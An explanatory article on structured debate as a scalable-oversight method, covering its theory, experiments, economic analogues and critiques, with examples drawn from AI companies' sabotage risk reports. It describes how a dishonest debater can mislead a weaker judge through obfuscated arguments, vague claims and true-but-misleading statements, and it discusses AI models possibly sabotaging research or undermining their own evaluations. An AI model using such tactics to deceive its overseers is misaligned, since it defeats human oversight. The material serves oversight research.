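# Structured debate as an aid to judging contested claims about AI risk

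## What a structured debate is, and why claims about AI risk are hard to judge

In a structured debate, two sides argue for opposing answers to a question under fixed rules, and a judge decides between them. The debaters and the judge can be people or AI models, and the judge usually knows less about the subject than the debaters do. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the format in 2018 for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. People already have to decide whether to believe what AI developers and their critics say about risk, and structured debate might help with that too.

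### The evaluator's problem

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an assessment of whether its own models might act against human interests. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models, meaning actions that serve goals nobody intended, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Regulators, board members and outside researchers then have to decide whether that conclusion is right.

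Claims about AI risk are hard to judge partly because there is so much to read. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the company issues a new one every three to six months. Readers can't skip to the conclusion either, because it depends on many smaller claims. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, which also sells the model, argues from experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, tests of the model's behaviour, and the further claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. An error in any of these might overturn the conclusion or might not matter at all.

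Even a reader with unlimited time would need expertise. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR is a California nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models. Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which asked whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. METR raised objections that a lay reader would probably have missed. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly a coin toss, and Anthropic asked follow-up questions only of the people whose answers implied more risk. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It was persuaded instead by its own testing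 and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR did not look deeply into one step of the argument, whether AI research gives early warning for fields such as cybersecurity, because it lacked the relevant expertise, and a board member is presumably worse placed to judge such claims.

Claims about AI risk also lack ground truth, a known correct answer against which to score a judgment. If a model is going to sabotage research, the proof comes after someone has decided to trust it. A year without incident proves little, because a risk that was never "very low" can also fail to materialise. Even claims about the present can be hard to check. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra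 of METR, who took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but promised a separate company analysis of where Anthropic stood against that policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

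Debate can help with the volume of material and the expertise needed to judge it, though it cannot supply ground truth. Two opponents who know the material can each look for passages that weaken the other side's case and explain why.

### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Later experimenters have usually assigned the answers, so that one debater always defends a right answer and the other a wrong one.

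Here is how that might go for one sentence in Anthropic's February report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The participants are the 16 staff in the survey, and the threshold is the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Suppose Alice has to argue that the sentence is accurate and Bob that it isn't. (The exchange is invented; the facts in it come from METR's review.)

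Alice opens by saying that, in the final tally, nobody held that the model met the threshold. Bob replies that five of the sixteen people had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". A judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice answers that Anthropic went back to the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The judge now leans towards Alice. Bob uses his last turn to point out that one of the five never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic still counted this person as a no. Alice has no reply, and Bob wins. METR came to the same view of the sentence, finding that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered.

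In a debate about where to go on holiday, the judge prefers Bali to Alaska until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, then prefers Bali again when Bob mentions the expedited service. Irving and colleagues, who give this example, would end a debate when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. The debate can still be short because it follows a single line of argument through a large tree of possible ones, and the judge never hears the other lines.

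But the fact that won Bob the debate came from private correspondence between Anthropic and METR. The judge would need to confirm that Bob didn't make it up, because Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals cannot be a lie. Bob's victory was also small, since METR still agreed with the report's overall conclusion.

The rules of debate vary between studies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had two human debaters write their openings simultaneously, then take turns with the judge. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be quoted from a story that the judge had not read. The judge saw neither speech in a round until both were in, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer and the delay would have revealed which one it was. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct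 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept every round simultaneous because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

Michael and colleagues also spelled out what everyone was playing for. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to go on. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally put on the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the judge's score was

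log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who has put 70% on the right answer scores −0.51 before any deduction, and one more round improves the final score only if it raises that probability above about 72.5%. Because the score is logarithmic, misplaced confidence lowers it sharply, so judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. This encourages calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's side, whether or not that side was correct. So if the honest debater tends to win, it must be because honesty is more convincing once an opponent has challenged it.

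### What to compare a debate with

To tell whether debates help a judge, we need to know the judge's accuracy both before and after reading them. When Carro and colleagues used the model Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, its accuracy fell from 85% before the debates to 79% after them, so debate may have made it worse (the drop fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance). Their human judges reached only 58% after the debates, but this was an improvement from 41%.

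The obvious comparison is therefore direct judging, in which the judge answers with no debater or adviser. For the same purpose, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior belief, which is what the judge thought before hearing any argument.

Debate can also be compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They meant consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for the common way of training AI models on human ratings, in which a person who can't tell true answers from false ones rewards whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy.

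The reader of a company's risk report is in roughly the same position, except that the company chooses its own side. This makes the report closer to open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests both open consultancy and the kind in which the answer is assigned. Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may be right more often than that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore starts from open consultancy and tests what various simple interventions add to it.

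Debate could also beat a lone adviser merely because the judge hears from both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this effect from the value of rebuttal by using a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate responds to the other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from rebuttal.

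All these comparisons depend on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. When there is an information gap, the debaters can read evidence hidden from the judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had a whole science fiction story, about 28,000 characters on average, and could reveal at most 1.8% of it per round. Since the stories were fictional, the judges could almost never guess the answer, and in 91% of debates their prior belief lay between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues hid no text, and relied instead on using a more capable model for the debaters than for the judges. Disputes about AI risk involve both kinds of advantage. METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and much of what the public can read is too technical for most people to assess.

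Every accuracy figure above also comes from questions with known answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are grey and need nuance. Regulators would want to use debate on questions about AI risk that nobody can answer yet, so researchers can't measure its accuracy there and anyone who proposes using it has to argue that the test results carry over.

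### What a debate is for

A debate can inform a single decision, such as a regulator's. The regulator must accept the consequences of that decision, so the verdict has to be right in that particular case.

Irving and colleagues, however, had training in mind. The judge's verdict becomes the reward that shapes the model, which can then answer questions without a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The scheme tolerates some wrong answers, provided that their share stays below a bound and a few mistakes can't do much damage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise evaluates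 debate mainly as a way of labelling rewards, using a critic, a debater whose task is to assess or attack an answer that another has proposed. Good results there are encouraging for training, but they are weaker evidence that a board member judging a debate will reach the right verdict.

People who disagree can also use a debate to map their disagreement. They look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute, and may not need a verdict. Rules for picking a winner can hinder this search. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches arguments admits defeat and loses, which they concede is unnatural for human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly departs from this competitive format by borrowing from mediation, so that the models work towards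 resolving their dispute.

"Multi-agent debate" is a separate technique with a similar name, in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then converge on an answer or vote for one. Quanta Magazine describes a 2023 study in which this made the models more accurate. The study had no judge, so its result has little bearing on whether a less informed person can tell which of two experts is right.

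### The main positions

Optimists agree with Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the truth has the advantage when both debaters are skilled. Others think debate helps only under certain conditions, such as when the debaters know more than the judge, and that people can check for these conditions beforehand. Sceptics answer that a skilled debater can mislead the judge, perhaps without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that framing affects how people interpret even truthful evidence. A more modest view is that a debate about AI risk can show people what they disagree about but will usually not resolve the disagreement.

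## The case that debate favours the truth

Optimism about debate starts from what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They don't say this is always so, and only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting, but they give several reasons to expect it.

### Why a debater who wants to win might tell the truth

A liar's story has to fit every fact the judge can check, including facts the liar never thought about, while the opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The debaters can say what they like, and each may show the judge one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and marks a spot as its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the spot is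 a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Bob now needs another lie that fits with the first, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

Often the players don't need to reveal any pixels. If Alice names the colour of a pixel and Bob knows she is wrong, he can win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, he is in effect accepting her claim. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play.

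The rules proposed by Irving and colleagues also make it harder for a liar to win. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, so a team can gain by making more points than its rivals have time to answer. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a weak extra argument gives the other side something else to attack. They worry that judges will find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the moving point may still sway the judge.

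Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but decided that this would make things worse. Nobody can say in advance what the honest answer to an open question is, so two debaters who could both win might settle on the same lie.

A debater in this scheme, unlike a defence lawyer, can choose what to argue for, and both debaters may choose the same answer. If lies usually lose, a debater who cares only about winning will pick the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that training will produce two debaters who tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other has missed. Experimenters who force one debater to lie are testing whether lies do usually lose.

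Some questions about AI risk may have no answer that anyone can defend today. On these, Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. An opponent who thinks the question can be settled has to give an answer and defend it. The reward needs careful balancing, because debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything.

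### Finding one bad step among 1,024

Some claims rest on more steps than a judge could check. Irving and colleagues use a count of prime numbers to show how a debate could handle such claims.

Suppose Alice claims, in a debate with Bob, that there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024. There are 172, and she has wrongly included 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. A judge working alone would have to test 1,024 numbers. Instead, the judge asks Alice to split her total in two, and she says there are 97 primes up to 512 and 76 after that. The judge checks only that 97 and 76 make 173. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob, who knows there are only 75 primes in the upper half, says so. Alice then has to split her 76, and Bob again picks the half with the error. After six rounds they are arguing about the sixteen numbers from 993 to 1,008, where Alice says there are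 two primes and there is only one. After ten rounds only 1,001 is left, and Alice loses when the judge finds that it is divisible by seven.

If Alice had said 172 at the start, she could have kept giving true counts whichever halves Bob challenged, and she would have been right about the last number they reached, so her best opening is to tell the truth. The same procedure works for any claim that rests on 1,024 checkable steps. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so in theory the judge has to read very little.

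Bob, the critic, has to choose correctly in every round. If he picks a half in which Alice's count happens to be correct, she can be truthful from then on and win with a false total. A critic who picks correctly 95% of the time in each round, independently, gets through all ten rounds only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% per round, about one false claim in ten survives. Bob would have to guess if Alice used an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

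The judge has an easier job, but must do it without making mistakes or being distracted by anything else the debaters say. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge may not need to understand the subject. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their disagreement to one inference about "functors" and "adjoints". Someone who has never seen these words can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Alice can't reject the premises as well, because she said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and whether a debater could slip in a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out.

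The claim must also divide cleanly into parts. Counts do, so an error in the total must come from an error in some part. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage research combined the incentives in training with tests and past experience, which can't simply be added up to reach "very low" risk. Irving and colleagues accept that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by something like addition, but may not work otherwise. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece. The other side can then attack a weak piece only if the debater who offered it has overstated its strength.

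Randomness is also a problem for debate. In a simulation with random variation at every step, a dishonest debater can choose the variation so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The critic then has no bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Stories about how AI will lead to a catastrophe, or how the world will avoid one, can have the same defect.

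### What a limited judge could settle in theory

To work out how hard a question this kind of debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For a question 60 symbols long, *n*³ is 216,000 steps, while trying all 2ⁿ possibilities would take about a billion billion.

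By itself, the program can answer questions in the class P, meaning those that some polynomial-time program can solve. If one adviser gives it a proposed proof, it can also settle questions in NP, where every correct "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, filling in a large sudoku may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is quick.

Many questions have no short proof of this kind. Consider whether Black can force a win from some position in Go, with a limit on the number of turns. Showing a strong first move isn't enough, because White has many replies, Black needs an answer to each of them, and White can reply again. In symbols, Black can force a win if

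∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *q* is the position, the *x*'s are moves, and H is the judge, who gives 1 if Black has won. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So there is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is a further move for Black, and so on until the judge counts the score.

If the number of moves is polynomial, the problems that fit this pattern make up the class that computer scientists call PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The formula also describes a debate. If Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", "yes" is correct exactly when Alice has a line of argument that beats everything Bob could say. Irving and colleagues conclude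 that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a perfectly played debate gives the right answer. In Go, for example, the judge only needs to know the rules and be able to count.

But perfect play is a very strong assumption. It means that each debater always finds the best thing to say, however much computation that takes, and nobody has played full-size Go that well. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, and they don't expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes a judge who is slow but never wrong. In practice, debate has to work with debaters who are good but not perfect. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters will sometimes miss an argument without setting out to mislead, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

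They also need the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. An AI developer can arrange this by using the same model on both sides. Even then, training might go in circles. The debaters could learn to be honest and, with no lies to catch, get out of practice at catching them, so that one could start lying again and win for a while. In disputes about AI risk between people and organisations, nobody guarantees that the two sides are equally strong. For example, METR lacked the expertise to look closely at a step in Anthropic's argument about automated research.

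### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one proper experiment, with software in every role. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely from those pixels. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit before the first pixel appeared. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit in advance, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

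| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, lie fixed in advance | After debate, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The gains in the main version are large, even though the scoring required the honest debater to beat all nine possible lies for each image. But with four pixels, letting the liar change its claim removed more than two thirds of the improvement, as the last column shows. This supports requiring each side in a debate about AI risk to state its claim before the arguments start.

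Speaking order also mattered. When the lie could change and there were four pixels, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when going second and 51.0% when going first.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, for instance, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, the honest debater would want to show an empty spot where an 8 has a line, but the rule didn't allow it. A critic who has read a company's confidential evidence but can't disclose it is in a similar position.

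The experiment shows that an honest debater can have a clear advantage over a liar, even when the judge sees almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence about debates that rely on arguments, because neither side could lie about a pixel and the judge had no reasoning to follow. The debaters also chose each pixel after testing 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, which no human debater can do with a regulator. The baseline was random pixels, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing pixels carefully rather than from debate, and an honest adviser working alone might have done as well or better.

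### What economists found about competing advocates

Economists had been studying a similar problem among people since the 1980s. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can hide facts but can't falsify them.

Competition is sometimes unnecessary. A car buyer who knows that mileage matters and that the seller wants a high price will assume the worst if the seller doesn't mention the mileage. The seller therefore does better to disclose it, unless it really is the worst. But this only works if the decision maker knows which facts to ask about and what the other party wants.

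A less sophisticated decision maker learns only what somebody chooses to reveal. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect such a person, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will then want to reveal what the other would like to hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state more exactly that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between two opposing answers meets this condition by design if one of the answers is correct. Ordinary commercial rivalry may not meet it, since two AI companies that compete for customers might both prefer that regulators never hear about a danger their products share.

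Rivalry can even reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company lets patients find out whether its drug will work for them, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, so neither company tells patients. If each could test the other's drug instead, each would have a reason to publish the rival's failures. An outside critic of an AI company therefore needs access to the company's models and evidence, and two companies reporting on themselves are a poor substitute for a debate.

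In these models the parties get information without effort. In practice somebody usually has to work to find it, which gives a different reason to want advocates. Tirole suggested in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) that this reason explains why governments have ministries with conflicting missions, when one might expect everybody to work for the public good. Dewatripont and Tirole developed the argument in *Advocates* (1999), and Beniers, Dur and Swank set out the reasoning in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

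Suppose a government is deciding whether to raise a budget, cut it, or leave it alone, and hires one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. The quality of evidence is hard to write into a contract, so her fee depends on the decision. If she finds a good case for raising the budget, she can stop and collect the fee for changing it. If she also finds a good case for cutting it, the two cancel out, the budget stays the same, and she gets nothing. The government could also pay her when the budget stays the same, but she could earn that fee without doing any work.

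Using two advocates solves this problem. Suppose each search costs $1,000 and finds evidence half the time, and an advocate receives $4,000 if the decision goes her way. She wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average she earns the $1,000 that her search cost. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. The government hears both sides and, on average, pays only the cost of the searches.

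Beniers and colleagues found a weakness in this when evidence arrives in stages. Once one advocate has found something, the other can at best bring the decision back to "no change", and has no reason to keep looking unless that outcome is also rewarded. All-or-nothing rewards could likewise leave a losing debater with no reason to keep trying. Irving and colleagues also worry that a losing debater will gamble on a misleading argument, just as a losing Go player starts a big fight, and they suggest graded scores as a remedy. The debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues had such scores, so they had a reason to keep trying to persuade a judge who had already turned against them.

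The economic results don't require anyone to care about the truth for its own sake, but they rely on assumptions about evidence that may not hold in practice. The advocates model and Milgrom and Roberts's model both assume that nobody can forge evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that in their model no party can drown out the others with useless messages, because the decision maker can process everything without effort, which a board member with a 186-page risk report cannot do.

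### Whether people are good enough judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that theory and machine experiments couldn't settle whether debate works with human judges. AI systems at the time were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Psychologists and other social scientists could then study the judges without waiting for better AI.

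Irving and Askell think the effect of debate depends on the judge. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach better conclusions than they would alone. But if a judge happily accepts anything that confirms their bias, debaters have a reason to keep confirming it, and the judge could end up worse off. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They call this only an intuition, and nobody knew at the time which side of the threshold people were on. The threshold might also vary so much from question to question that even good judges fall short on many.

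Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test whether the *winning* strategy in a debate is honest. This is harder to test than whether honest people usually win. Most experts have spent their careers trying to explain things truthfully and have little practice at building a false but consistent story. If experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because the dishonest debaters are unskilled at lying. Irving and Askell would therefore train the debaters and keep the ones who win most often, but a better liar might still exist.

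Human liars also reveal themselves by how they answer. In the cat-and-dog game, a judge can ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest debater lists them easily, while the liar struggles. An AI liar might not struggle, so a success that depended on this trick would be weak evidence that debate works with AI. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these clues.

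Transcripts have problems too, as Irving and Askell found when they tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson sat in while the debaters wrote the transcript, with little interaction, and chose the liar as the winner. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected an easily fixed mistake. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the result to other judges. A debate about an AI company's risk report would presumably also need a judge who can ask questions throughout, since the judge could misread a threshold or a probability without either side noticing.

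Irving and Askell hoped that some people would prove to be "superjudges". They had in mind Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Practice and brief training improved forecasters and might also improve judges. Researchers have to test judges first on questions whose answers are known, so Irving and Askell wanted to learn whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. If they don't, good results on physics or law would give little reason to trust the same judges on a question that nobody can yet answer.

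## The case that a judge can be argued out of the truth

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people play Irving and colleagues' debate game using questions about physics. Dishonest debaters found several ways to avoid getting caught. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop most of these, but one trick survived every change, and they came to think it might seriously limit what debate can do.

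### Dodging and rewording

Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano therefore made the format more rigid. Each debater states a set of claims, the opponent can object to any of them, and the next round covers one claim and the objection to it. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

A dishonest debater could still make several claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one claim to challenge, but none of them was false. Under the revised rules, debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer.

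The rules also had to be changed to discourage overconfidence. If Alice says something is 99.99% likely and Bob correctly says 98%, a judge who picks whoever came closer to the outcome will choose Alice 98% of the time. The revised rules instead score the stated probabilities, much as Michael and colleagues later scored their judges, so debaters no longer gain by exaggerating.

Vague wording was harder to deal with. Alice might say a company "tested its model for sabotage". If Bob shows the tests were brief, she can reply that she only meant that some tests took place. If he doesn't, the judge may imagine they were thorough. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't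 choose the most convenient meaning. Alice must either settle every detail in advance, which gives Bob something definite to attack, or risk contradicting herself.

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle questions whose full argument is exponentially long, provided that a person could understand each step and the debaters have unlimited computing power. It suits AI models because a developer can copy them, but a regulator can't copy the people who wrote a risk report. Questioning them separately would be a partial substitute, though they could agree on their answers beforehand.

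### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination doesn't help if Alice doesn't know where her own error is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice has to argue that it has no such factors. She picks some number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again. Questioning a copy of her doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know either. In the earlier debate about primes, if Bob had had to guess in every round, he would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching Alice's error.

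Barnes and Christiano accept that the judge should not be fooled by the RSA-2048 argument, because finding factors is known to be hard and Bob's failure to produce one is little evidence about whether they exist. But they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these looked much more like honest ones.

In their recipe, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. Then she defends the subclaim the same way, and so on. Eventually she is either defending something true, which is easy, or has got so many false statements accepted that she can prove almost anything from them.

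The judge then hears Alice say that every step is very probably right, and Bob say that some step must be wrong although he can't tell which. The judge would hear the same thing if a dishonest critic were attacking an honest argument. Checking a single step rarely helps, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is right too. Honest arguments can also be very long. Barnes and Christiano started to write out two of them, and each had around 30 points with less than half of the argument done. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even 99% might not be enough, because if an argument has 60 necessary steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only about 55%.

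Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw, so the argument must be either fairly short or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the best reply so far. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

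Suppose Alice claims that ten checks on an AI system all work. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it, in this case one for each check.
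3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A computer uses Bob's probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers to the subclaims, and works out what these imply for the main claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that.
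6. When the remaining claim is small enough to check, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Now suppose that one check is broken and neither debater knows which. Bob can give the main claim a probability of zero and each check a 90% chance of working, and add that exactly one is broken. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. If she picks check 4 and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it works and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. Since it works nine times out of ten, she breaks even on average. To gain on average, she would need to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

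If all the checks work and Alice can show it, Bob can't win by pretending to have doubts. Whenever he says 90%, she says this is too low and gains 0.1 without any risk. The stakes rise with each round, so what Alice wins when the judge decides at the end is more than anything Bob gained by lying earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without vastly more computing power than Alice. They construct his strategy by having Alice play against herself many times and adjusting the probabilities wherever she could have exploited them.

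However, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

and the argument is more stable the smaller ρ is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, and ρ comes to 4, however many studies there are. The argument about the ten checks has a ρ of 10, because it fails if any one of them does. A 1% doubt about each check can become a 10% doubt about the whole.

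Alice's guaranteed average score is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels at which she breaks claims down. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. A score of 1/10,000 is probably too small to notice in practice. The bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice needs to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

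A true argument can therefore lose because it is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell delicate true arguments from delicate false ones, and it seems safer to reject both. Alice needs only one stable way to make her case, but there may not be one. The proof itself shows how easily errors can hide. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the current co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

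In theory, the protocol answers the objection for claims that someone can support with a stable argument. It is less reassuring for a regulator with one decision to make, because Bob's guarantee holds on average over many questions, and he could still lose on the one the regulator has to decide.

### How much work honesty takes

Irving and colleagues assumed that debaters play perfectly, but perfect play could take an honest debater exponentially many steps. A liar could then win just because the truth took too much computation to work out.

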